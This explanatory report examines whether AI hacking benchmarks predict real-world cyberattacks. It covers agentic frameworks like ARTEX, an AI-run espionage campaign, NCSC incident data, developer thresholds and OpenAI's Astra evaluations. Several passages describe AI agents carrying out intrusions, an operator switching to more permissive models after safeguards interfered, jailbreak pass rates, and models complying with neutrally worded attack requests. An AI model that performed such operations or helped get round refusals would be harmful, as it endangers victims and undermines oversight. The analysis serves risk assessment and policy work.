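RAND chose its volunteers' targets and decided who got a model, whereas criminals choose their own targets and decide whether to use a model. A criminal who already makes money with stolen passwords may see no reason to change methods. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that hacking tests don't account for these choices and are therefore weak evidence of the risk a model poses.

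### Why attackers might ignore a capable model

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work for the network company Cisco, divide risk assessment into naming a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the consequences. A benchmark names a hazard, such as a model that finds flaws in code. It also helps to estimate the frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works. But the frequency depends on adoption too, which they expect four factors to drive:

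- *Cost*: the model does existing work for much less money.
- *Scale*: one attacker can go after many more victims at once.
- *Accessibility*: people can use the model without much expertise or preparation.
- *Evasion*: attacks that use the model get past defences at least as often as before.

The harm then depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people can carry out attacks with it.

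Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports between 2022 and 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes doesn't measure what makes these scams work.

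The phishing counts don't show that criminals ignored language models, though. If every gang had replaced its human writers with a model and sent the same number of emails, the counts would have stayed flat. The closure of Freenom could also have hidden a rise. The data support only the conclusion that cheaper writing didn't quickly lead to many more reported attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may just be slow.

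They see a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool an image classifier. One early paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, but they know of no documented case of attackers using the mathematical technique to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

### A hundred requests for help

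Lukošiūtė and Swanda used a public catalogue of attackers' techniques to write 100 requests that an attacker might make to a chatbot during an operation. They wanted to show how capability and risk can differ. Each request is for help with one small task, such as fixing a faulty script, and has both a neutral version and one that states the malicious purpose. They ran every request five times on three models and checked the answers to the neutral versions by searching for expected strings or running the scripts the models wrote.

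| Model | Complied when the purpose was stated | Complied with neutral wording | Correct with neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The same models complied with only 8–34% of 40 blatantly criminal requests from an existing benchmark. A test built on such requests therefore makes refusals look much more protective than they are. But the neutral requests are hard to refuse because a system administrator might make them too.

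Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate despite the high compliance. In their judgement, the help speeds up learning a little but doesn't cut costs sharply, let one person attack many victims, or enable a complete novice to finish an attack. They didn't observe any attackers or measure how much an attacker could have done with a search engine, although they recommend such baselines to others.

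Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that, if nobody can predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They accept that any list of adoption factors will be incomplete, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities.

Their paper also makes two conditional predictions that can be checked against later events. In January 2025, building a hacking agent often took a custom scaffold and a lot of skill. They wrote that adoption might spread if these requirements stopped being an obstacle, and that attackers would be more likely to use openly downloadable models if these kept up with commercial ones.

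### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, the agents carried out 80–90% of the operations, including choosing valuable targets, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and collecting credentials. People intervened fewer than seven times, at critical decision points. Jones's *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations to reduce cyber risk* adds that the attackers used Claude Code and that Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

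Anthropic is in a good position to know that AI took part, because it runs the model and can see what users ask it to do. The 80–90% figure is less certain, because it depends on how the company counts operations, and outsiders don't have the records.

The capability involved is close to what cyber ranges test. Yet in the same month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of its 13 simulated attacks from start to finish. The results don't conflict, because the models and targets were different. But a model that never completes an attack alone may still carry out most of one while a person makes a few decisions along the way, and a range that counts only unaided completions would miss this.

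Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how users organised the model's work, had replaced technical skill as what distinguished high-risk users from low-risk ones. The sample includes only Claude users who were caught, so it probably underrepresents careful attackers and those who prefer other models.

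### Ready-made attack agents

By autumn 2026, evidence was coming from many organisations, and much of it concerned ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing tool that appeared in July. ARTEX is a ready-made scaffold in which the operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Security agencies call such tools *agentic offensive frameworks*.

Microsoft attributes ARTEX attacks to criminals and state-sponsored groups, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on telecommunications companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes some of Microsoft's evidence. In one campaign, a group made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, and went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In another case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public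 code for leaked secrets to stealing data from a cloud store.

A high number of sign-in attempts is weak evidence of AI, because simple password-guessing programs can also make many attempts quickly. Rapid moves from one stage of an attack to the next are stronger evidence, and ARTEX sometimes leaves recognisable traces of its tools. Microsoft says that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. Of the skills tested, these cases most closely match reconnaissance, the use of stolen credentials and planning over many steps.

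Check Point, another security company, obtained more direct evidence. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), Check Point researchers found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had accidentally exposed their full databases, including their instructions and the agents' steps. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the agents worked on 292 objectives, exchanged 400,791 messages and produced 230 findings without further prompting from the operator. Across the installations, agents exploited serious flaws, some of which let them run code remotely, and one carried out a supply-chain compromise (an attack that reaches victims through a supplier they trust).

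The cryptocurrency campaign earned its operator \$0, and its agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. It would still have scored well on a benchmark that counted findings. Peng and colleagues had a similar result, with agents that found many flaws in smart contracts but never made a profit from them.

Ten installations are a small sample, and operators who leave their own databases open may be less skilled than most. Chinese models dominated, most often from the DeepSeek Flash family, and only three installations had American models configured. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive models. For these attackers, a test of a cheap model that anyone can download would have been more relevant than a test of the strongest commercial models, which are the focus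 of much of the concern about tests.

These cases fit what Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected, except on evasion. Someone else had built the scaffold, the models were cheap, and one operator could pursue hundreds of objectives. But the frameworks trade stealth for speed, which makes them easy to detect, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Attackers adopted them anyway, presumably because many targets weren't watching or couldn't react in time. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system takes an hour.

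### The November count

*Serious cyberattacks increase 50% in past year, UK security agency says* (Tech Digest, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the NCSC had yet to face an attack initiated by AI. A year later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC about incidents involving agentic frameworks. The agency's two statements aren't directly comparable, because a person can start an attack that AI then assists.

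According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, so the November figure was more than six times the monthly average for that period. But nobody has published the six-month total. The comparison would be true if the NCSC received seven reports in November after one in each of the previous six months, or 700 after 100 a month.

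Prime Minister Andy Burnham disclosed the comparison on 30 November, according to Head Topics' *Andy Burnham Pushes G-20 AI Accord Amid Rising Cyber Threats*. He was speaking to a parliamentary committee three days after a cyberattack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. He said AI tools had enabled that attack, and Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) quotes his reason as "the speed and nature of the activity". IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government hasn't identified the tools or methods and that its assessment isn't a completed forensic finding. Until investigators publish more, outsiders can't tell which of the tested capabilities the attackers used, if any.

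In the wider group of incidents, the NCSC found that attackers were using weak programming interfaces, default or leaked credentials and configuration mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports the agency's statement that they were exploiting neither new memory-corruption bugs nor known flaws that victims had failed to patch. The attackers therefore did not use the skill with memory-corruption bugs that ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure. Their attacks were more like the tasks in cyber ranges, although they also tried many organisations to find an easy one, which no range tests.

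### Do attackers need new exploits?

*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) suggests that attackers might not use a model's exploit-writing skill because criminals want easy money and flaws that are years old keep them "well fed". In September 2026, Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days and little evidence that attackers were commonly using AI to create them. He expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it could carry out an entire attack and was cheap enough.

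Figures from the NCSC's latest annual review, which covers the year to August 2026, largely support his view. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and social engineering. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, exploitation of public-facing applications or exploitation of remote services. The last two can involve a software flaw, but the published figure doesn't separate zero-days from old flaws or configuration mistakes.

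Stolen credentials may have become less dominant. Jones cites Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, in which exploiting vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of breaches and overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years. This is evidence against the idea that attackers can ignore software flaws, but it doesn't show that they need new ones, because organisations leave so many entries in the exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue unpatched. The study's patching figures are for 2025, so most of its breaches probably happened before ARTEX existed.

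Meanwhile, the number of known flaws has risen steeply. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC chief Richard Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Martin also reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation by 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true if attackers were mostly using agents to find leaked passwords and misconfigured systems rather than to exploit newly discovered flaws.

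### How fast do exploits follow disclosure?

If models are helping attackers turn patches into exploits, exploitation should be following disclosure more quickly, but the available statistics are poor. The Hacker News' *From Exposure to Exploitation* (2026) states that in 2025 attackers exploited over 32% of vulnerabilities on or before the day each received a CVE number. It doesn't identify the source or say what the percentage is a share of. It is presumably a share of the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, since they exploit only a small fraction of all published vulnerabilities.

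Even with a clear source, the figure would be weak evidence about exploit-building benchmarks. A model that learns from a patch can help attackers only after the patch comes out. Exploitation before that date depends on finding a zero-day or on a leak. The statistic combines these earlier cases with exploitation on the day itself, some of which could have begun with a published patch. A better measure would track the median delay between disclosure and first exploitation each month, counting only flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure. Data from 2025 alone still couldn't show any effect of the much stronger models of 2026.

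Attackers might not be using models to write new exploits, either because the skill doesn't work outside a laboratory or because they have easier options. In 2026, developers' own agents reached real systems during tests, which shows that some of the tested capability carries over. Easier options are therefore a likelier explanation, at least for attackers with access to comparable models, which most may not have had. In June, Michael Price of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that models could not yet reliably exploit vulnerabilities at scale, and that their most important advance was in planning and replanning multi-step attacks. The attacks of the following autumn relied on that ability much more than on new exploits.

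If defenders remove the easy openings, attackers may need the harder skills. An exploit benchmark that is a poor guide to attacks in 2026 could then become a good one a few years later.

### What the record leaves out

The record of AI-assisted attacks includes only attacks that somebody detected, recognised as AI-assisted and reported. Agentic frameworks are unusually easy to recognise because they send bursts of varied requests. A model-written exploit produced on the attacker's own computer looks much like one written by a person, and the victim never sees the conversation that produced it. The record therefore probably overstates the share of AI-assisted attacks that use noisy frameworks and understates the share that use model-written exploits. The NCSC's finding that attackers weren't using new flaws applies only to the incidents the NCSC knew about.

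The share of AI-assisted attacks that victims recognise can also change over time, so reports can rise even if the number of attacks doesn't. Suppose 100 such attacks happen every month and victims recognise and report five of them, so the NCSC receives 30 reports in six months. If the attacks then make headlines and the agency explains what to look for, victims might recognise and report 31 of the next 100. That month's reports would exceed those of the previous six months combined.

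A similar effect may have contributed to the November figure, since the NCSC published its guidance on agentic attacks on 24 November, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that the security company Infrawatch saw a sharp rise in ARTEX servers in early November. Infrawatch counts servers on the internet, so its figures don't depend on what victims recognise, but some of those servers may belong to legitimate testers. CISA has also responded to many incidents involving these frameworks in the United States.

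Several of the companies that publish this evidence sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about AI. AI developers can see misuse of their own services but not of models that run on an attacker's own machine. If attackers move from commercial models to downloadable ones, developers could see less misuse even as total misuse rises.

Delays also mean that a lack of observed attacks in October can't refute a test result from September. Espionage groups try to remain unnoticed, so investigators may not find this month's intrusions until next year, and counts for recent months are less complete than counts for older ones. Attackers may also need months to build a new capability into their tools.

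Even the baseline for ordinary attacks is uncertain. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* gives 204 nationally significant incidents for the year to August 2025, or about four a week. The review for the following year gives 80, or about one and a half a week. These figures imply a 61% fall while AI models became far better at hacking. But during that second year, Horne said the rate was still about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The rate may have dropped sharply afterwards, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents. Until that is clear, the fall is not reliable evidence for either side.

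### Predictions made in advance

To find out whether tests predict attacks, evaluators would have to record their predictions before the attacks happen. Otherwise, almost any result can look like a success. Someone who already knows the 2026 record could pick cyber ranges and say they predicted the rise of automated attack chains, or pick exploit benchmarks and say they wrongly predicted a wave of new exploits.

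In an early assessment, the NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. It later said that the increase to 2027 would highly likely come from improvements to existing techniques rather than new kinds of attack, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The second forecast has held so far, since the 2026 attacks used familiar techniques. But neither forecast gives a number of attacks, and volume could have risen without AI. Correct forecasts would also validate a particular benchmark only if the NCSC had derived them from its scores.

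A useful prediction would name the kind of attack, the attackers, the period and the source of the data. For instance, an evaluator could give a probability that the median delay between a patch and the first exploit will fall below seven days in the first half of 2027. The evaluator could check this prediction without establishing whether AI was involved. The evaluator should also record which test results the prediction depends on.

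Somebody then has to compare it with a forecast that ignores the tests. One common measure is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose that, for a set of similar events, a forecaster who uses only past attack trends gives each one a probability of 50%, while another who also uses test scores gives each one 80%. If 80% of the events happen, the first forecaster averages 0.25 and the second averages

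$$0.8 \times (0.8-1)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.8-0)^2 = 0.16.$$

In that case, the test scores have improved the forecast. If only half the events happen, the second forecaster averages 0.34 and would have done better to ignore the tests. A single event can't show whether the test scores help, so the comparison needs dozens of predictions, preferably about different techniques and groups of attackers.

A third forecaster could add cost, scale, accessibility and evasion to the test scores. If this forecaster did no better than the second, these adoption factors would add nothing useful, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism would matter much less in practice. EPSS shows that such checks are feasible, since its makers compare its probabilities with later exploitation attempts. But EPSS has thousands of flaws to learn from, whereas only a few AI models come out each year.

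Evaluators would also need outcome data that don't depend on which victims choose to report. They could keep a fixed set of decoy systems online, with the same software and weaknesses every month, and record how soon intruders arrive and how far they get. The NCSC expects current frameworks to interact with such decoys. Stealthier attackers might avoid the decoys, so investigators would still have to examine a random sample of real breaches, using the same procedure for each and including breaches that nobody suspects involved AI.

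## How do developers and governments decide what a result means?

A developer that has to decide next week whether to release a model can't wait to see whether dozens of forecasts come true, so it has to act on test results. If the model passes a test, the developer can conclude that it is able to do the task, but concluding from a failure that it isn't able to requires more evidence.

### What does a pass or a failure support?

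A pass shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. To claim that it could also attack a real system, the developer needs a test at least as hard as the real attack. A failure supports "not capable" only if the test was no harder than the real task and the testers put serious effort into elicitation. A model that fails a harder test might still manage the real task, and a model that fails with a poor scaffold or a small budget might have passed with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

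Easy tests are therefore better for ruling out a danger, and hard tests are better for establishing one. AISI's range The Last Ones was an easy test because nobody defended the network. After Mythos Preview completed the range, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. If the model had failed despite a large token budget, the failure would have been more reassuring because there were no defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the harder Zero Energy range are much less reassuring. Zero Energy had no reused passwords or forgotten machines, so Sol might still succeed against an ordinary company that has them.

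Elicitation can matter just as much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a dangerous skill. In an invented test, a model without the skill fails 90% of the time, and a model with the skill fails 40% of the time because the scaffold is poor. If the model fails, the chance that it has the skill anyway is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

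If better elicitation reduces the failure rate of a model with the skill to 5%, the same calculation gives about 5%. Running five tests with the same poor scaffold would help less than it seems, because whatever hid the skill in one test would probably hide it in the others.

### The developers' thresholds

Large AI developers publish *thresholds*, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company adds safeguards or restricts the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the cyber thresholds of six companies that belong to this industry body, as they stood in January 2026. In paraphrase, three of the companies set these levels:

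| Developer and level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal |
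| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI repeated its Critical conditions almost word for word in September. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind entries describe their January policies, which may have changed later.

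OpenAI's thresholds describe feats that a test could demonstrate, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which no capability test can establish by itself. The same result could put a model over one company's threshold but not another's.

According to the forum, developers broadly agree on two dangers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that completes a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats discovering zero-day exploits as a major step. The frameworks generally contain little about skilled, well-resourced groups, although the forum notes that these groups may be the most able to cause great harm.

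Developers agree much less on what the words in their thresholds mean. Several thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but no one has settled how much that is. One company could regard the 18-point gain for novices in RAND's trial as significant, while another could dismiss it because of the wide margin of error. The forum also found little consensus on what counts as security "best practice", which affects any threshold that mentions well-protected targets.

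The forum recommends basing a decision on several tests, because one result is unlikely to be enough, but says it is unclear which combination would be. It suggests checking whether the model does significantly better than other available resources at tasks such as planning an attack, finding a zero-day or moving through a network. Some flexibility is sensible when benchmarks go out of date within months. But it also means two companies could get identical scores and make different decisions without breaking their own policies, and outsiders would have no fixed rule to check them against.

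The public benchmarks are of little help in judging whether a model has reached the highest thresholds. On the forum's partial list, the two that developers cite most widely are Cybench, which consists of puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary programming. Neither involves a hardened target, so a developer needs other evidence to decide whether its model can break one.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

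On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. The announcement gave no scores. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High rather than Critical.

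"Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI no longer had good enough evidence to say the model fell short of Critical, which is a weaker claim than saying it had reached Critical. As a precaution, the company still paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and it set up monitoring of the model's reasoning wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training.

Acting on a mere possibility makes sense when a mistake in one direction costs far more than a mistake in the other. Suppose precautions cost $C$ and would prevent an expected loss of $L$ if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worthwhile if the probability of danger, $p$, satisfies

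$$pL > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a delay costs \$20 million and would prevent a loss of \$1 billion, it is worth it whenever the chance of that loss is above 2%. These figures are invented, and a developer would have trouble estimating the real ones, but they show why a finding of "cannot rule out" can be enough to justify a pause.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Meeting either of the two Critical conditions is sufficient, and OpenAI didn't specify which one it was relying on. Most of its published evidence concerns the zero-day condition. It cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the two zero-days Astra found and used in the test on recent V8 flaws, and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system.

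This evidence doesn't cover every part of the condition. The ExploitBench score concerns known flaws, so it shows that Astra can write exploits but not that it can discover flaws. The condition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, while the announcement describes attacks on V8, one browser and one operating system. The condition also requires the model to work without human intervention. OpenAI's plain-language summary says that Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps, and the announcement doesn't explain what the experts did in the expert-led assessments.

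OpenAI also ran private benchmarks, so it may have more examples than it published. The public evidence makes the designation plausible but isn't enough for outsiders to confirm it. A mistaken "Critical" would probably do less damage than a mistaken "High" because "Critical" leads to more precautions, although it would also keep useful tools from some defenders.

OpenAI requires two sets of safeguards for a Critical model, one against misuse by people and one against unauthorised actions by the model. The second set also applies during development, because a model could cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work.

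### Did Astra break "hardened" targets?

OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular found that Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI concluded that both Astra models could compromise a "simulated, hardened enterprise network", as Infosecurity Magazine reports. These claims seem to conflict, but each organisation uses the word for something different:

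| Who uses the term | What it refers to | What is known about the protections |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, "fully hardened" | Targets that Astra didn't break | No definition in its report on Astra |
| OpenAI, "hardened" | A browser and an operating system that Astra broke | OpenAI names neither the products nor their settings |
| AISI, "hardened" | Zero Energy, which both Astra models broke | Separate account systems, protected internal traffic and endpoint protection, but no security team, Credential Guard off and some patches missing |
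| Meta, "best-practice-protected" | A corporate network in one of Meta's own thresholds | Fully patched, for example, with a second proof of identity at login |

Irregular may use fully hardened to mean that a target has every normal defence running, unlike the browser whose sandbox it had switched off. Zero Energy probably wouldn't meet that standard. It also falls short of Meta's example, because its software lacked recent patches. AISI had said after the Mythos Preview test that it wanted to simulate "hardened and defended environments" that included real-time incident response. Zero Energy had no incident response, so by that description it was hardened but not fully defended.

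Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the word, but the tests themselves also differed. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges mostly involve a single product. An attacker can take over a whole network even if each product on it resists attack, for example because an administrator's account has access to machines it doesn't need. A model could therefore fail to break into a well-protected phone and still take over a network with strong security controls. Time might matter too. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost 43 hours, but Irregular's report on Astra gives no time limit to compare with that.

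The meaning of the word also affects whether Astra is Critical. OpenAI's other Critical condition requires a model to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy fits much of this, since AISI gave the models only an objective and they found a route that nobody had planted. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, says that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both are Critical.

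That is reasonable if "hardened" means what AISI means by it, although the attack still didn't quite run from start to finish, because the models effectively began inside the network and stopped at a password hash. If the threshold means what Irregular calls fully hardened, Irregular's tests provide no example of Astra meeting it. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements defines the word. Testers give readers more information when they list the protections that were running than when they only call the target hardened.

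### What do tests with safeguards off say about the public product?

AISI obtained its Zero Energy results with safeguards off and warns that they don't reflect how the models perform in public use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards to see how much the safeguards help, and once more as close to release as possible.

A test with safeguards off is relevant to anyone who gets past the safeguards, steals the model or has permission to use it without safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gives defenders more access through its Daybreak Blue programme, and its published exploit scores for Astra describe the version available there rather than the default product. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, says that the public GPT-6.2 Astra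 has stricter limits and that OpenAI vets people before giving them the model's cyber features.

But such a test can't measure how often an ordinary user could carry out an attack. Testers have to leave the safeguards on and have skilled people try to get around them to measure that. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra therefore let through 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

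Even 8.5% might be a lot if attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But they aren't really independent, and refusals are only one layer of protection. Separate classifiers also check for misuse, and OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so repeated attempts may make the next one harder. On the other hand, attackers look for new jailbreaks beyond the ones OpenAI chose to test.

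An attack also requires much more than a single answer. A run like those on Zero Energy takes many hours, and a monitor could stop it at any point, so combining the 8.5% with the 100% success rate on Zero Energy would not give a success rate for the public product. AISI notes that attackers would also have to gain initial access to a network and avoid or outpace its defenders. Mathur suspects that these barriers may not meaningfully stop an attack, but neither the range nor the jailbreak test measured that.

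### Why open-weight models change the answer

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. They can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a test with safeguards off is close to a test of the public product. Once the model is released, the developer can't respond to a worrying result by restricting access, because people already have copies. The developer therefore has to test the model before release, and the tests should include versions retrained for hacking.

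Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on commercial models can help. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, puts the lag at four to six months. Help Net Security quotes his forecast that open models with capabilities like Astra's will probably appear during 2027.

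GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027. This extrapolation is rough because an open model that matches a closed one on AISI's shorter tasks could still fail on a long attack like Zero Energy, and no developer is obliged to release the next strong model openly.

If the forecast is right, OpenAI's restrictions give defenders some months to prepare. That time could be very useful, but mainly to organisations that spend it patching their systems. A government can't assess the risk just by checking whether the safeguards on this year's commercial models hold.

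### How the NCSC read the December result

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Haigh cautioned that the Zero Energy results aren't proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

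These statements are consistent because many companies are less secure than the simulated one, so a model could defeat some poorly protected networks without being able to defeat every hardened one. Haigh gave no figure for the share of networks at risk, and repeated runs on a single network couldn't have provided one.

He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Such an analysis for the clinic might have been based on the assumption that only a skilled team could link many steps into an attack, and that no skilled team would bother with a clinic. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of \$168 on Zero Energy undermines that assumption, at least for an attacker who already has a foothold in the network and a model without safeguards. The clinic therefore has good reason to revise its estimates of the skill and cost of an attack, but not its estimate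 of how much it would lose if someone stole its records.

Haigh's advice included fixing vulnerabilities within hours, taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and preparing to isolate and restore machines after an attack. He acknowledged that none of this was new. These measures also protect against ordinary criminals, so organisations that follow them benefit even if AI attacks prove rarer than feared. The NCSC can therefore give this advice on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to ban a product.

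### The classified US benchmark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave US federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (IBM, *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision about each model, according to Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

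Under the order, the government asks developers for voluntary access to covered models for up to 30 days before wider release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order explicitly bars using its provisions to justify mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

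The White House says it met the deadline. In early August, an official said the framework was complete and talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified but not public, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

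The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner lists several unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

A ban on sharing would affect AISI, which is part of the British government, but it evidently didn't stop all of AISI's tests before release. Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, and UNIAN's report implies that the model came out about two weeks before the results of 1 December. If both are right, AISI had access to the model several days before the public did.

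On 3 December, US officials met six companies to discuss a separate voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. CNA doesn't mention the classified benchmark among the milestones it lists.

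Keeping the benchmark tasks secret prevents developers from training their models on them and, as Hickok acknowledges, keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that outsiders can't find out where the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. The government could describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does, and publish which models have crossed it without losing either advantage, because neither step would reveal the tasks.
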